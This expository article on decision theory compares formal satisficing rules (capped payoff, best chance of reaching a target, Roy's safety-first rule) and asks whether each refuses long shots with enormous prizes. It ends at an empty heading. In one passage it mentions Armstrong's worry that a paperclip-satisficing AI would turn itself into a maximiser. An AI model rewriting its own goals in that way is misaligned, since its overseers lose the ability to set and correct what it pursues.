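# Satisficing and rare large gains: which formal versions refuse a long shot, and what happens when the agent sets its own target

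## What is satisficing, and what counts as refusing a rare large gain?

An agent satisfices when it looks through its options until it finds one that is good enough, and takes that one whether or not a better one exists. A maximiser instead looks for the best option. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in two papers, from 1955 and 1956, as an alternative to the perfectly informed and perfectly calculating "economic man" of textbook theory. The agent's target is the payoff level that counts as good enough. Simon called it the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

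Maximisers have an awkward habit of giving up something decent and certain for a tiny chance of something enormous. An agent with a target, content with 9, seems to have no reason to stake it on a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000. Whether it keeps the 9 depends on what "good enough" means for an option with an uncertain payoff, which can be formalised in several ways.

### Simon's proposal

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), began with what standard theory demands of an agent. The agent must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes, and know which outcome each option leads to, or at least how probable each outcome is. Simon saw no evidence that people do or can perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted procedures that fit the information and computing power that organisms actually have. This programme is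 called bounded rationality, a term Simon introduced in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

Simon's main simplification was to reduce the agent's payoffs to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might treat every offer above $15,000 as satisfactory and every offer below it as unsatisfactory. This can save a great deal of effort. In two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that there were about 10^24 legal continuations over the next sixteen moves. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he reduced the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

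The obvious objection to satisficing is that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller compares each with an acceptance price rather than with other offers (how to set that price is a question about search). He also replied that if extra money quickly loses its value to the seller, a scale with only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may fairly approximate the seller's true preferences. In both cases the target is a shortcut for an agent that cannot see or weigh everything.

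Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, considers a stronger kind of satisficing, in which an agent knows all its options and their ranking but still picks a lesser one because it aims at the good enough for its own sake. He distinguishes this agent from one who wants as much of the good as possible but gives some of it up for another reason, such as respect for somebody's rights. Tucker thinks nearly all published defences of satisficing defend only the second agent. He also thinks the three best-known objections to choosing the good enough for its own sake fail, which leaves a stalemate. This dispute is about motives, so it mostly doesn't affect the formal rules for choosing among gambles, which specify how an agent ranks its options but not why.

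### Payoffs, gambles and the long shot

An option's payoff, written X, is what it yields. A sure option has one possible payoff. A gamble has several, each with a probability, and its expected payoff E[X] is the sum of the possible payoffs after multiplying each by its probability. Suppose an agent has this menu:

| Option | What it pays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sure 8 | 8 | 8 |
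| Long shot | 100,000 with probability 1/1,000, otherwise 0 | 100 |

An agent that maximises expected payoff takes the long shot, which is far better by that measure. But the agent will win nothing 999 times in 1,000. The expected payoff of 100 is an average over many plays, and even someone who played 1,000 times would have about a 37% chance of never winning.

More generally, a long shot pays H with a very small probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is pH. The maximiser prefers it to a sure payoff s whenever pH is greater than s. If p is 1/1,000, any prize above 9,000 beats the sure 9. If p is one in a billion, the prize has to exceed 9 billion. For any finite sure payoff and any positive probability, there is a finite prize large enough to make the maximiser prefer the long shot. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this property recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities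 and enormous values*.

Many people find that hard to accept, and have for three centuries. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in a letter in 1713, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip contributes 1/2 × $2 = $1 to the expected payoff, a first head on the second flip contributes 1/4 × $4 = $1, and so on without end. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, and a maximiser should pay any finite price to play. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4. The expected payoff is infinite only because it includes endless long shots. A first head on the thirtieth flip, for example, has roughly one chance in a billion and pays roughly a billion dollars, so it adds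 as much to the expected payoff as a head on the first flip.

The mathematician Gabriel Cramér replied in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that twenty million is no more useful than ten million. His reply separates an amount from its utility, a number u(x) for how much the agent values the payoff x. An expected-utility maximiser averages these numbers instead of the raw amounts. Utility is bounded if there is a ceiling it cannot exceed, however large the payoff. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calculates that a ceiling at about $17 million lowers the highest reasonable price for the game to a little over $25. It also records the common objection that another dollar is always worth something, however large the sum.

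That objection counts against a scale that goes flat, but a bounded scale can keep rising. The function u(x) = x/(x + 1) increases with every extra unit and never reaches 1. If utility has no ceiling, diminishing value does not rule out an infinite sum, because one can raise the prizes until the game pays 2^n units of utility instead of 2^n dollars.

A more recent puzzle has no coin, and the other party names the stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people. The stranger is almost certainly bluffing. But stating a vastly larger number takes only a few more symbols, and one standard way of assigning probabilities lowers a hypothesis's probability only as its shortest description gets longer. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks,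 so the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the threat's implausibility. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why. The arithmetic is the same for a long shot, although a long shot offers a gain and the stranger threatens a loss.

### When does an agent refuse?

An agent may pass up the long shot for different reasons, but it refuses in the strict sense only if it strictly prefers a modest sure payoff to the long shot however large H is, with p held fixed. On the menu above, it must prefer the sure 9 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of any finite prize, whether 100,000 or 100 billion. This definition also covers the mugger, whose offers become less credible as he raises the stakes, provided the agent never prefers a lower chance of a prize to a higher chance of the same prize. An agent that meets this condition and refuses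 every prize at one chance in a thousand will also refuse every prize at one in a billion.

An agent with the utility function x/(x + 1) refuses in this sense, because the sure 9 is worth 0.9 to it and the long shot is always worth less than 0.001. But a ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee refusal. With u(x) = x/(x + 100,000), which is also bounded by 1, the sure 9 is worth about 0.00009 and the long shot 0.0005, so the agent gambles. Whether an agent with bounded utility refuses depends on whether the sure payoff is worth at least p times the ceiling.

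Turning down one particular prize is a weaker condition. Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff. The sure 9 is then worth 3 and the long shot at 100,000 is worth about 0.32, so the agent keeps its 9. If the prize rises to 10 million, the long shot is worth about 3.16 and the agent takes it. Someone who saw only the choice at 100,000 could wrongly conclude that the agent would refuse the long shot however large the prize.

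Indifference is a separate case, in which the agent ranks the sure 9 and the long shot as equals. Something outside its ranking then has to settle the choice, perhaps a coin toss or the order in which the options appear. The agent could decline the long shot one day and accept it the next without being inconsistent.

A rule may also merely permit the agent to decline the long shot. If the rule only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, and both the sure 9 and the long shot are acceptable, the agent may take either. The agent doesn't have to be indifferent between them. Simon's house seller finds $16,000 and $25,000 equally acceptable but can still prefer $25,000. The agent also doesn't need to be able to rank every pair of options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, theorists who drop the assumption that an agent can compare any two options allow that it may neither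 prefer one option to another nor be indifferent between them.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, roughly, it sometimes ranks a payoff as no worse than any larger payoff at a very slightly lower probability. Because "no worse" includes ties, a timid theory may only permit an agent to pass up the larger gain. Refusal requires ranking the smaller payoff as better.

Refusing long shots also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years at a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years at 0.999 squared, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the chance by a further 0.1%. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a theory which does not endorse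 such a final gamble must either deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next or be timid. A timid theory holds that, at some step, a slight loss of probability outweighs or at least matches any gain in the prize.

### Four ways to write down "good enough"

Under Simon's own rule for uncertain options, the agent first identifies the outcomes that would be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them. The long shot can pay 0, so it fails for any target above 0, however large the prize. The rule is so strict that it also rejects a gamble that pays 100,000 in all but one case in a million and 0 in that one. Simon acknowledged that there may be no option that qualifies. He saw something like this caution in people when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring very large profit or ruin, at odds that nobody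 could compute. They disliked that choice and tried to invent safer ones that the problem did not allow.

Most options in life carry some chance of falling short, so a usable rule has to bring in probabilities. With t for the target, there are four main ways to do it:

- The content-on-average rule: accept any option whose expected payoff reaches the target. Its score is min(E[X], t).
- The capped-payoff rule: maximise E[min(X, t)], the expected value of the smaller of payoff and target.
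- The best-chance rule: maximise P(X ≥ t), the probability that the payoff reaches the target.
- The minimum-chance rule: accept any option that reaches the target with at least a required probability, such as 95%.

The quantity in the capped-payoff rule is also called "expected minimum payoff", which is easy to misread. "Minimum" here means the smaller of the payoff and the target, which the agent finds for each outcome before averaging, not the worst payoff the option could yield. Choosing by the worst payoff is a much older rule, max-min, which ignores probabilities and which Simon listed among the classical rules.

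A coin flip pays 20 on heads and 4 on tails, and the agent's target is 10. The worst payoff is 4. The expected minimum payoff is 7, because the capped-payoff rule reduces the 20 to 10 before averaging it with the 4. The content-on-average score is 10, because the payoffs are averaged first, which gives 12, and that average is then reduced to the target. Given a choice between the flip and a sure 5, an agent that follows max-min takes the 5, while one that follows the capped-payoff rule flips the coin.

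## Does capping the payoff at the target make an agent refuse rare large gains?

An agent that averages its payoffs before comparing them with its target can be content with a gamble that it will almost certainly lose. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagined an agent that values every extra paperclip equally and is content once its expected number of paperclips reaches 9, for instance when it is 90% sure that it has built ten. Armstrong worried that such an agent would turn itself into a maximiser. A commenter on the post raised a different problem. The agent would also be content with a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10.

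The commenter thought it more intuitive for a satisficer to maximise E[min(paperclips, 9)]. Winning then counts as 9 paperclips instead of 10^101, and the gamble scores 9 × 10^-100, so the agent would rather make nine paperclips.

### Averaging first or capping first

Armstrong's agent follows the content-on-average rule, whose score is min(E[X], t). The commenter's agent follows the capped-payoff rule, whose score is E[min(X, t)]. The capped-payoff score is never higher, because min(X, t) never exceeds X or t, so its average can't exceed E[X] or t. The scores are equal if every possible payoff lies on the same side of the target. They differ if the payoff can land on either side, because averaging before capping lets payoffs above the target make up for payoffs below it. In a long shot, a single very unlikely outcome makes up for all the others.

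Here are both scores for a sure 9, a sure 8 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000:

| Option | Content-on-average, target 9 | Capped-payoff, target 9 | Content-on-average, target 10 | Capped-payoff, target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sure 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Long shot | 9 | 0.009 | 10 | 0.01 |

With a target of 9, the content-on-average agent ranks the long shot level with the sure 9 and above the sure 8. With a target of 10, both sure payoffs fall short and the agent strictly prefers the long shot. More generally, at any target and any positive p, a large enough prize makes the long shot better than a sure payoff below the target and equal to one that reaches it. So the agent never strictly refuses a long shot whose prize is large enough, and when it can't reach its target safely it is as reckless as a maximiser.

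Armstrong's readers disagreed about a milder case, a choice between 20 paperclips for sure and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. One was certain that a satisficer would take the 20. Another replied that both options clear the target, so the agent is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker. The second reader is right about the content-on-average rule. Under the capped-payoff rule, the agent takes the 20, as the first reader said, because the sure 20 scores 9 and the gamble scores 8.1.

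The capped-payoff and content-on-average rules can be confused even when written as formulas. A later commenter proposed a score of 9 if E(paperclips) is at least 9, and E(paperclips) otherwise. This formula caps the expectation, so it is the content-on-average rule, but Armstrong replied that it was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. An expected-utility maximiser has to assign a utility to each outcome before averaging, as the capped-payoff agent does with u(x) = min(x, t).

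### How small a chance does the capped-payoff agent refuse?

A long shot pays H with probability p and otherwise nothing, so with a target of t its capped score is p × min(H, t). However large H becomes, the score can't exceed pt. A sure payoff s at or below the target scores s, so the agent refuses the long shot whenever p is less than s/t. A sure payoff above the target scores t, which beats every long shot with p below 1.

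The agent refuses a long shot only if the target is low enough. Given a choice between a sure 9 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large prize, it takes the 9 at any target below 9,000. At exactly 9,000, a large enough prize produces a tie. At a target of 20,000, a long shot at 100,000 scores 20, so the agent gives up the sure 9. In the paperclip gamble, where the chance of winning is 10^-100, the agent would prefer the gamble to nine sure paperclips only if the target exceeded 9 × 10^100.

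If no possible payoff exceeds the target t, the cap has no effect and the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of expected payoff. An agent with a target of one million will give up a sure 9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000, as an ordinary maximiser would.

The same calculation gives a finite value for the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n dollars if the first head comes on flip n. With a target of $1,024, or 2^10, the first ten possible prizes each contribute $1 to the expected value. The remaining prizes all count as $1,024 and have a combined probability of 1/1,024, so together they add $1. The game is therefore worth $11 to this agent, and doubling the target adds only $1 more.

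### The rule as a way of avoiding shortfall

A capped payoff is the target minus whatever is missing from it. In symbols, min(X, t) = t − max(t − X, 0), where the last term is the shortfall. Taking the average of both sides gives

E[min(X, t)] = t − E[shortfall].

For a fixed target, maximising the expected capped payoff is therefore the same as minimising the expected shortfall. With a target of 9, the sure 8 always falls short by 1. The long shot falls short by 9 in 999 cases out of 1,000, so its expected shortfall is 8.991 and its expected capped payoff is 0.009.

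Finance has a family of risk measures based on the same quantity. Investors usually worry about missing a target return, but the variance of returns also counts a surprisingly good year as risk. In 1977 Peter Fishburn proposed measuring risk by below-target returns alone. His measure raises the shortfall to a power α before averaging it, and a larger α represents a stronger aversion to large misses. At α = 0 the measure is the probability of missing the target, regardless of the size of the miss. At α = 1 it is the expected shortfall, and at α = 2 it weights large misses more than proportionately.

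Fishburn's investor, however, weighs this risk against the expected return. The capped-payoff agent refuses long shots only because it gives the expected return no weight of its own. Suppose an investor with a target of 9 scores each option by its expected payoff minus 99 times its expected shortfall. The sure 9 scores 9, and the long shot with a prize of 100,000 scores 100 − 890, or about −790, so the investor refuses the long shot. But as the prize grows, the expected payoff rises while the penalty stays at 890, and the investor takes the long shot once the prize passes about 899,000. With a heavier penalty, the investor would still take the long shot, but only for a larger prize.

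The capped-payoff rule is also closely related to maximising the chance of reaching a target. If payoffs are never negative, the capped score divided by t equals the chance of reaching a target equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t.

### Buying a ticket out of one's own wealth

A person offered a lottery ticket usually has some money already, and what matters is how much they will have afterwards. Suppose the agent has wealth w, below its target t, and the ticket costs c. The prize is large enough to carry a winner to the target. If the agent keeps its money, it scores w. If it buys, it scores t with probability p and w − c otherwise. Buying is better when

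pt + (1 − p)(w − c) > w,

which simplifies to p > c/(t − w + c). With a target of 100 and a ticket that costs 1, the results are:

| Wealth | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Buys if the chance exceeds 1/91, about 1.1% |
| 50 | Buys if the chance exceeds 1/51, about 2% |
| 90 | Buys if the chance exceeds 1/11, about 9% |
| 99 | Buys if the chance exceeds 1/2 |
| 100 | Never buys unless it is certain to win |
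| 101 or more | Indifferent |

The agent becomes more cautious as it approaches the target, because a win can add less to its score while a losing ticket still costs the same. At the target of 100, buying a ticket can only lower its score. At 101, it can buy a losing ticket and still have 100, so both choices score 100 and the cap no longer makes it refuse. Whether it buys then depends on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by expected uncapped payoff, it will spend its surplus, as a maximiser would, on any ticket for which pH exceeds the price.

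### Promises and threats

The cap limits what an agent can gain but not what it can lose. Suppose an agent has 9, which is also its target, and a stranger demands 5 and promises an enormous reward that will arrive with probability q. Paying has an expected score of 4 + 5q, which is less than 9 for any q below 1, so the agent keeps its money.

Suppose the stranger instead threatens a loss of L that follows a refusal with probability q. Refusing then scores 9 − qL and paying scores 4, so the agent pays whenever qL exceeds 5. At odds of one in a trillion, the stranger only has to threaten a loss of more than five trillion. The mugger in Yudkowsky's puzzle makes a threat, so if this agent counts deaths as losses and puts no limit on how bad they can be, it hands over the five dollars.

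Beckstead and Thomas call this pattern negative recklessness. A theory is negatively reckless if, for any bad payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff is so bad that facing it at that probability is worse than getting the first payoff for sure. A capped-payoff agent with no limit on its losses is negatively reckless, though it refuses long shots for large gains.

A lower limit on payoffs helps. If the agent can't lose more than the 9 it has, refusing scores at worst 9 − 9q, and it pays only if the threat has more than a 5/9 chance of coming true. But this protection depends on the agent having no wealth above its target. With wealth of 1,000 and a target of 9, it can pay the 5 and still score 9, while refusing scores slightly less than 9 for any positive q. It would pay up to 991 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin, since money above the target has no value to it. Armstrong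 describes the same tendency in remarking that an agent with bounded utility might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. Such an agent can always slightly reduce the chance that it has miscounted.

A lower limit is also hard to defend if the losses are other people's suffering. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two options, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads makes 10^10 people suffer for a year, and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. In the second, heads makes 10^80 people suffer for a year, and tails gives that person two enjoyable days. If a year of suffering for 10^10 people is already close to the lower limit, the extra victims hardly count, and the extra enjoyable day makes the second option better. Beckstead and Thomas see little to recommend the idea that additional suffering matters less when there is already more of it.

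### What refusal costs

An agent that ignores everything above its target places no value on many gains that most people would want. With a target of 9, it is indifferent between a sure 9 and a sure million, and between 9 and 9 plus a free lottery ticket. If it breaks ties in favour of the larger expected payoff, it will take the better option in both cases. But no tie-breaker helps if the alternative carries even a small risk of falling slightly below the target. Offered a million with probability 0.999 and 8.99 otherwise, the agent scores the gamble at 8.99999 and keeps its 9.

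Agents whose utility keeps rising towards a ceiling have a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas describe two options that depend on a fair coin. One offers 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and the other offers 10^80 years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is very near the ceiling, the agent gives up a 50% chance of a happy life 10^70 times as long to avoid a 50% chance of one more hour of misery. Each outcome is as likely as the other, so it is difficult to explain this choice as sensible caution about long shots.

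The capped-payoff rule is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it ranks getting the target t as no worse than getting any larger payoff at a slightly lower probability. Getting t with probability p scores pt, and any prize with a lower probability q scores at most qt.

Their argument that timidity is hard to escape relies on the devil's trades with the dying person, each of which cuts the chance of winning by 0.1% of its current value. After 6,905 trades, the chance is below one in a thousand. If a large enough prize could make each trade an improvement, the last ticket would be better than the sure payoff. An agent that refuses a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, however large the prize, must therefore either turn down at least one trade no matter what prize it offers, or have preferences that don't carry over from one comparison to the next.

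An agent with a capped payoff eventually refuses to trade for a larger but less likely gain, but it stops while its chances are still good only if its target is modest. The first four tickets are for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and an agent with a target of 100 years values them at 1, 9.99, 99.80 and 99.70, so it makes two trades and refuses the third. With a target of 10^5,000 years, it would make 5,000 trades and end up with a ticket that has less than a 0.7% chance of paying out.

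Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which the agent starts with only a 10% chance of success, since stopping may seem reasonable when it is protecting something it almost certainly has. A raffle will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket. A modified version saves 10,000 lives if the ticket is drawn, except that in 1% of those cases the mechanism fails and saves 999. The modified version looks much better. Repeating the change 1,000 times, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one fewer life in the failure case, produces a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and nothing otherwise. If each change is an improvement, so is the whole series, and a theory can't prefer the original raffle merely because its chance of success is 0.1 percentage points higher. A capped-payoff agent with a target of 1,000 lives rejects the first change. It scores the original raffle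 at 100 and the modified one at 99.999, because it ignores the 9,000 extra lives but still counts the one fewer life saved when the mechanism fails.

If the target covers the total amount of good in the world, refusal also depends on events that the agent can't affect. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, people live in a utopia whose records show a happy history, but historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, and another would benefit a few people only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already at or near the ceiling, so the first policy adds almost nothing to the capped payoff. The agent may therefore choose the second policy, which will almost certainly help nobody. If there is a hard cap and the recorded history already exceeds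 it, the agent makes this choice however unlikely it is that the records were faked. An agent that refuses long shots at enormous gains can therefore still take long shots at small ones.

Kowalczyk argues in *Saving Fanaticism* that refusing the long shot is a mistake when the payoffs are lives saved. A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can head for only one. It would certainly reach the small island, which has one inhabitant, but it has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, which has four. A captain who caps the payoff at any target below three lives heads for the small island.

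Now suppose the captain doesn't know which of the five people is on which island, and each is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each a better chance, 4/15. Kowalczyk argues that learning who is where shouldn't change the answer, since the numbers saved are the same and it doesn't matter who they are. By the same argument, if n people are on the small island, m are on the large one and p is the chance of reaching the large one, the large island is better whenever pm exceeds n, however small p is.

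Kowalczyk still thinks that people can reasonably hesitate over such offers in practice. Suppose a reliable expert reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so nobody could be confident that the offer beats saving one person for sure. This justifies hesitating over particular estimates, but it doesn't support a cap, which would rule out the offer even if the probability were exactly right.

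### Tarsney's case against general refusal

Few real choices are between a sure thing and a long shot. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives the example of a voter whose candidate may already have about an even chance of winning. Voting raises that chance very slightly, while staying at home guarantees an hour of television whoever wins. Tarsney argues that anyone who dislikes chasing tiny probabilities should also dislike giving up a sure improvement for a tiny change in a middling probability. He calls the requirement to prefer the sure thing anti-fanaticism, and distinguishes a narrow version, for simple long shots, from a general one that covers cases like the voter's.

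A capped-payoff agent can satisfy the narrow version without behaving as the general one requires. Suppose its target is 10 and it already has a probability r of an enormous payoff, with 0 otherwise. A sure improvement of 1 raises its score by 1 − r, since the improvement adds nothing if the enormous payoff arrives. Raising the probability of the enormous payoff by p adds 10p. If r is 50%, the agent prefers the higher probability only if the increase is more than five percentage points. If r is 99.9%, an increase of more than 0.01 percentage points is enough. A sure improvement is always at least as good as the increase in probability only if it is 10 or more, which is enough to reach the target by itself.

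Tarsney's main result is that no agent can satisfy the general version without giving up something very plausible. Suppose an agent always prefers a sure improvement of 1 to a shift of one in a thousand in probability, whatever the stakes. It holds a ticket that pays 1,001 in each of 1,000 equally likely states. It is then offered a trade that lowers the payoff in the first state by 1,000, from 1,001 to 1, and adds 1 in every other state. The agent accepts because it treats the trade as a sure improvement with a small shift in probability. The next trade lowers the payoff in the second state by 1,000 and adds 1 in every other state, and so on through all 1,000 states. The agent accepts each trade as an improvement, but it ends with a sure 1,000 instead of the sure 1,001 it started with.

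The agent needs only the principle that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, which Tarsney calls Minimal Dominance, to judge the final ticket worse. Its preferences are then circular. The remaining assumption is that every outcome could be at least a little better. Tarsney regards circular preferences as the least implausible way out, because an agent that ignores only very small probabilities might need 10^15 trades to complete a circle. He still considers the circularity a serious drawback.

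The capped-payoff rule avoids the circle by giving up Minimal Dominance. With a target of 9 and steps of 9 instead of 1, the first ticket pays a sure 9,009, the last pays a sure 9,000, and no ticket in between can pay less than 9, so the agent is indifferent among all of them. It never trades its way into a loss it recognises, but only because it doesn't prefer 9,009 to 9,000. Tarsney discusses such a flat-topped utility function as a strong form of "rational satisficing", and notes that it comes very close to satisfying the general version. The function also needs a flat bottom to cover threats. He doesn't find the view at all plausible, since it treats differences between very good outcomes as irrelevant to any decision under risk.

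A utility function that keeps rising towards its ceiling prefers 9,009 to 9,000, but it fails the general version because a fixed improvement adds almost no utility close to the ceiling. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, an agent with such a function may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for sure. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow gaps in their preferences, so that an agent need not rank the sure thing against the gamble.

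### Why some theorists accept a ceiling anyway

Defenders of bounded utility think unbounded utility is worse. Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, argued in 1977 that someone with unbounded utility would give up a long, happy and useful life for a lottery with one chance in 10^100 of some better prospect and death otherwise. Aumann found this about as hard to accept as infinite utility.

Beckstead and Thomas also give a more formal argument that any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, conflicts with two simple principles. The first is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every state. The second is that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Under a reckless theory, one can choose a series of prizes so that a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is always better than getting the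 previous prize for sure. The first principle then implies that a gamble offering all these prizes at those chances is better than each of them. The second implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible. A ceiling on utility prevents this. To an agent with a target of $1,024, the St Petersburg game is worth $11, which is less than many of its possible prizes.

Reckless agents also tend to become obsessed with infinite payoffs. For any sure finite payoff and any positive probability p, a reckless agent prefers some finite prize at probability p, so it also prefers an infinite prize at probability p. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on looking for one instead of building a utopia. A capped-payoff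 agent counts an infinite payoff as t, like any other payoff above the target.

A cap is more convincing for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that extra years eventually stop adding value to one person's life, but they allow that it might be so, and they find the idea less plausible for other goods. A cap makes sense for someone who needs exactly $1,024 to pay a debt, but it is much harder to justify for a rescuer with a target number of people to save, because anyone beyond that number has as much to lose as those within it.

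An agent that is unsure whether to cap its payoff may not be able to keep refusing long shots. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, and takes into account every theory it finds at all credible, its utility function is normally a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. The sum is unbounded if even one of those functions is. For example, an agent that gives 99% weight to the capped payoff min(x, 9) and 1% to the plain payoff x ranks options exactly as Fishburn's investor does with a penalty of 99 on expected shortfall. It gives up a sure 9 for the one-in-a-thousand long shot once the prize passes about 899,000.

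## Does an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target refuse them?

The capped-payoff rule gives an agent partial credit for coming close to its target. That is wrong for someone who must repay 9 by midnight to a lender who accepts nothing less, because 8 is then no more use than 0. The best-chance rule fits this case better because it scores each option only by P(X ≥ t), the chance of reaching the target.

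An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target refuses a long shot when it has a safe way to reach the target, and takes it when no other option has a better chance. If the target is 9, the sure 9 always reaches it, the long shot at 100,000 reaches it one time in a thousand, and the sure 8 never does. The agent takes the 9, however large the long shot's prize. If its only options are the sure 8 and the long shot, it takes the long shot, because the 8 can't reach the target. It would do the same if the odds were one in a billion, or if the prize were only 9. A capped-payoff agent would keep the 8 in each of these cases.

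The best-chance agent and the capped-payoff agent also respond differently to a stranger who makes improbable promises and threats. Suppose the best-chance agent has exactly its target of 9 and the stranger demands 5. Paying would leave it with 4 and certain to fail, so it refuses however large the threatened loss, as long as the threat isn't certain to come true. But if it has only 8 and no other way to reach 9, it will hand over all 8 for any promise of at least 9 that has some chance of being kept. The capped-payoff agent with no limit on its losses is vulnerable to threats instead, because a large enough one could make it pay.

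### From safety first to satisficing

*Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) notes that A. D. Roy proposed the rule for investors in 1952 under the name "safety first". Roy called the target the disaster level, and his investor minimises the chance of ending up below it.

Investors seldom know the exact probabilities, so Roy worked with an option's average payoff μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely payoffs spread around that average. *Safety Third* (2015) explains that he relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its average. If μ is above t, the chance of falling short of t is at most σ²/(μ − t)². Roy's investor therefore picks the option with the highest (μ − t)/σ.

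For the long shot at 100,000, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 3,161, so with a target of 9 the ratio is 0.029. A larger prize increases the standard deviation along with the average, so at one chance in a thousand the ratio can never exceed about 0.032. An option with an average payoff of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 has a ratio of 0.75, so Roy's investor prefers it to the long shot however large the prize is.

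*Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) reports that Roy also required the expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level, and that leaving out this condition can lead the investor to borrow heavily in pursuit of the target. But the condition doesn't rule out a long shot with a big enough prize. With a target of 9, the long shot passes because its expected payoff is 100, while the sure 8 fails.

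Abraham Charnes and William Cooper connected the rule with Simon's idea in 1963. Their paper *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* compared three aims for planning under uncertainty: the highest expected value, the lowest variance and the highest probability of reaching a set level. It used the third, the "P model", to study satisficing. *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Kirby, 1965) explained the model's appeal. A planner who maximises expected value may choose a plan that would yield an enormous gain but will almost certainly fail, while the P model may select one with a lower expected value and a very good chance of success. This comparison assumes that some plan has a good chance of success. If none does, the P model selects the plan least likely to fail, which may be a long shot.

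### A utility function with one step

The best-chance rule is a special case of maximising expected utility. Let u(x) be 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise. Then

E[u(X)] = 1 × P(X ≥ t) + 0 × P(X < t) = P(X ≥ t).

This is Simon's scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory payoffs, except that the agent now averages over outcomes instead of requiring them all to be satisfactory. *Safety First* (Levy and Sarnat, 1972) presented Roy's principle as an expected-utility principle, and *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses the same step function to formalise Simon's satisficing.

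The function is flat on both sides of the step, so the agent is often indifferent. It values 9 and a million equally, and likewise 8 and 0. Charnes and Kirby expected their P models to have several optimal solutions because the planner gains nothing by exceeding the set level.

The flat part below the target prevents the agent from keeping a sure 8. Other rules share this feature. In 2009 Brown and Sim proposed axioms for what they called satisficing measures, and *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (Huang, 2018) restates them. Such a measure gives the highest possible score to any option certain to reach the target, and zero, the lowest possible score, to any option certain to miss it. With a target of 9, the sure 8 scores zero, so an agent that ranks options by a satisficing measure can't strictly prefer it to a long shot. The capped-payoff score isn't a satisficing measure, because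 it gives the sure 8 a score of 8.

The agent could also care about how much it gets. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* describes a model by Levy and Levy in which an investor maximises a weighted average of an ordinary utility function and the chance of staying above the disaster level. Whether such an agent refuses the long shot depends on the utility function. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and utility is min(x, 9)/9, where x is the payoff. The sure 8 then scores 0.444 and the long shot 0.001, so the agent keeps its 8. If utility is simply x, the sure 9 scores 5 and the long shot about 50, so the agent gives up even a sure payoff that reaches its target.

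### Why attitude to risk flips at the target

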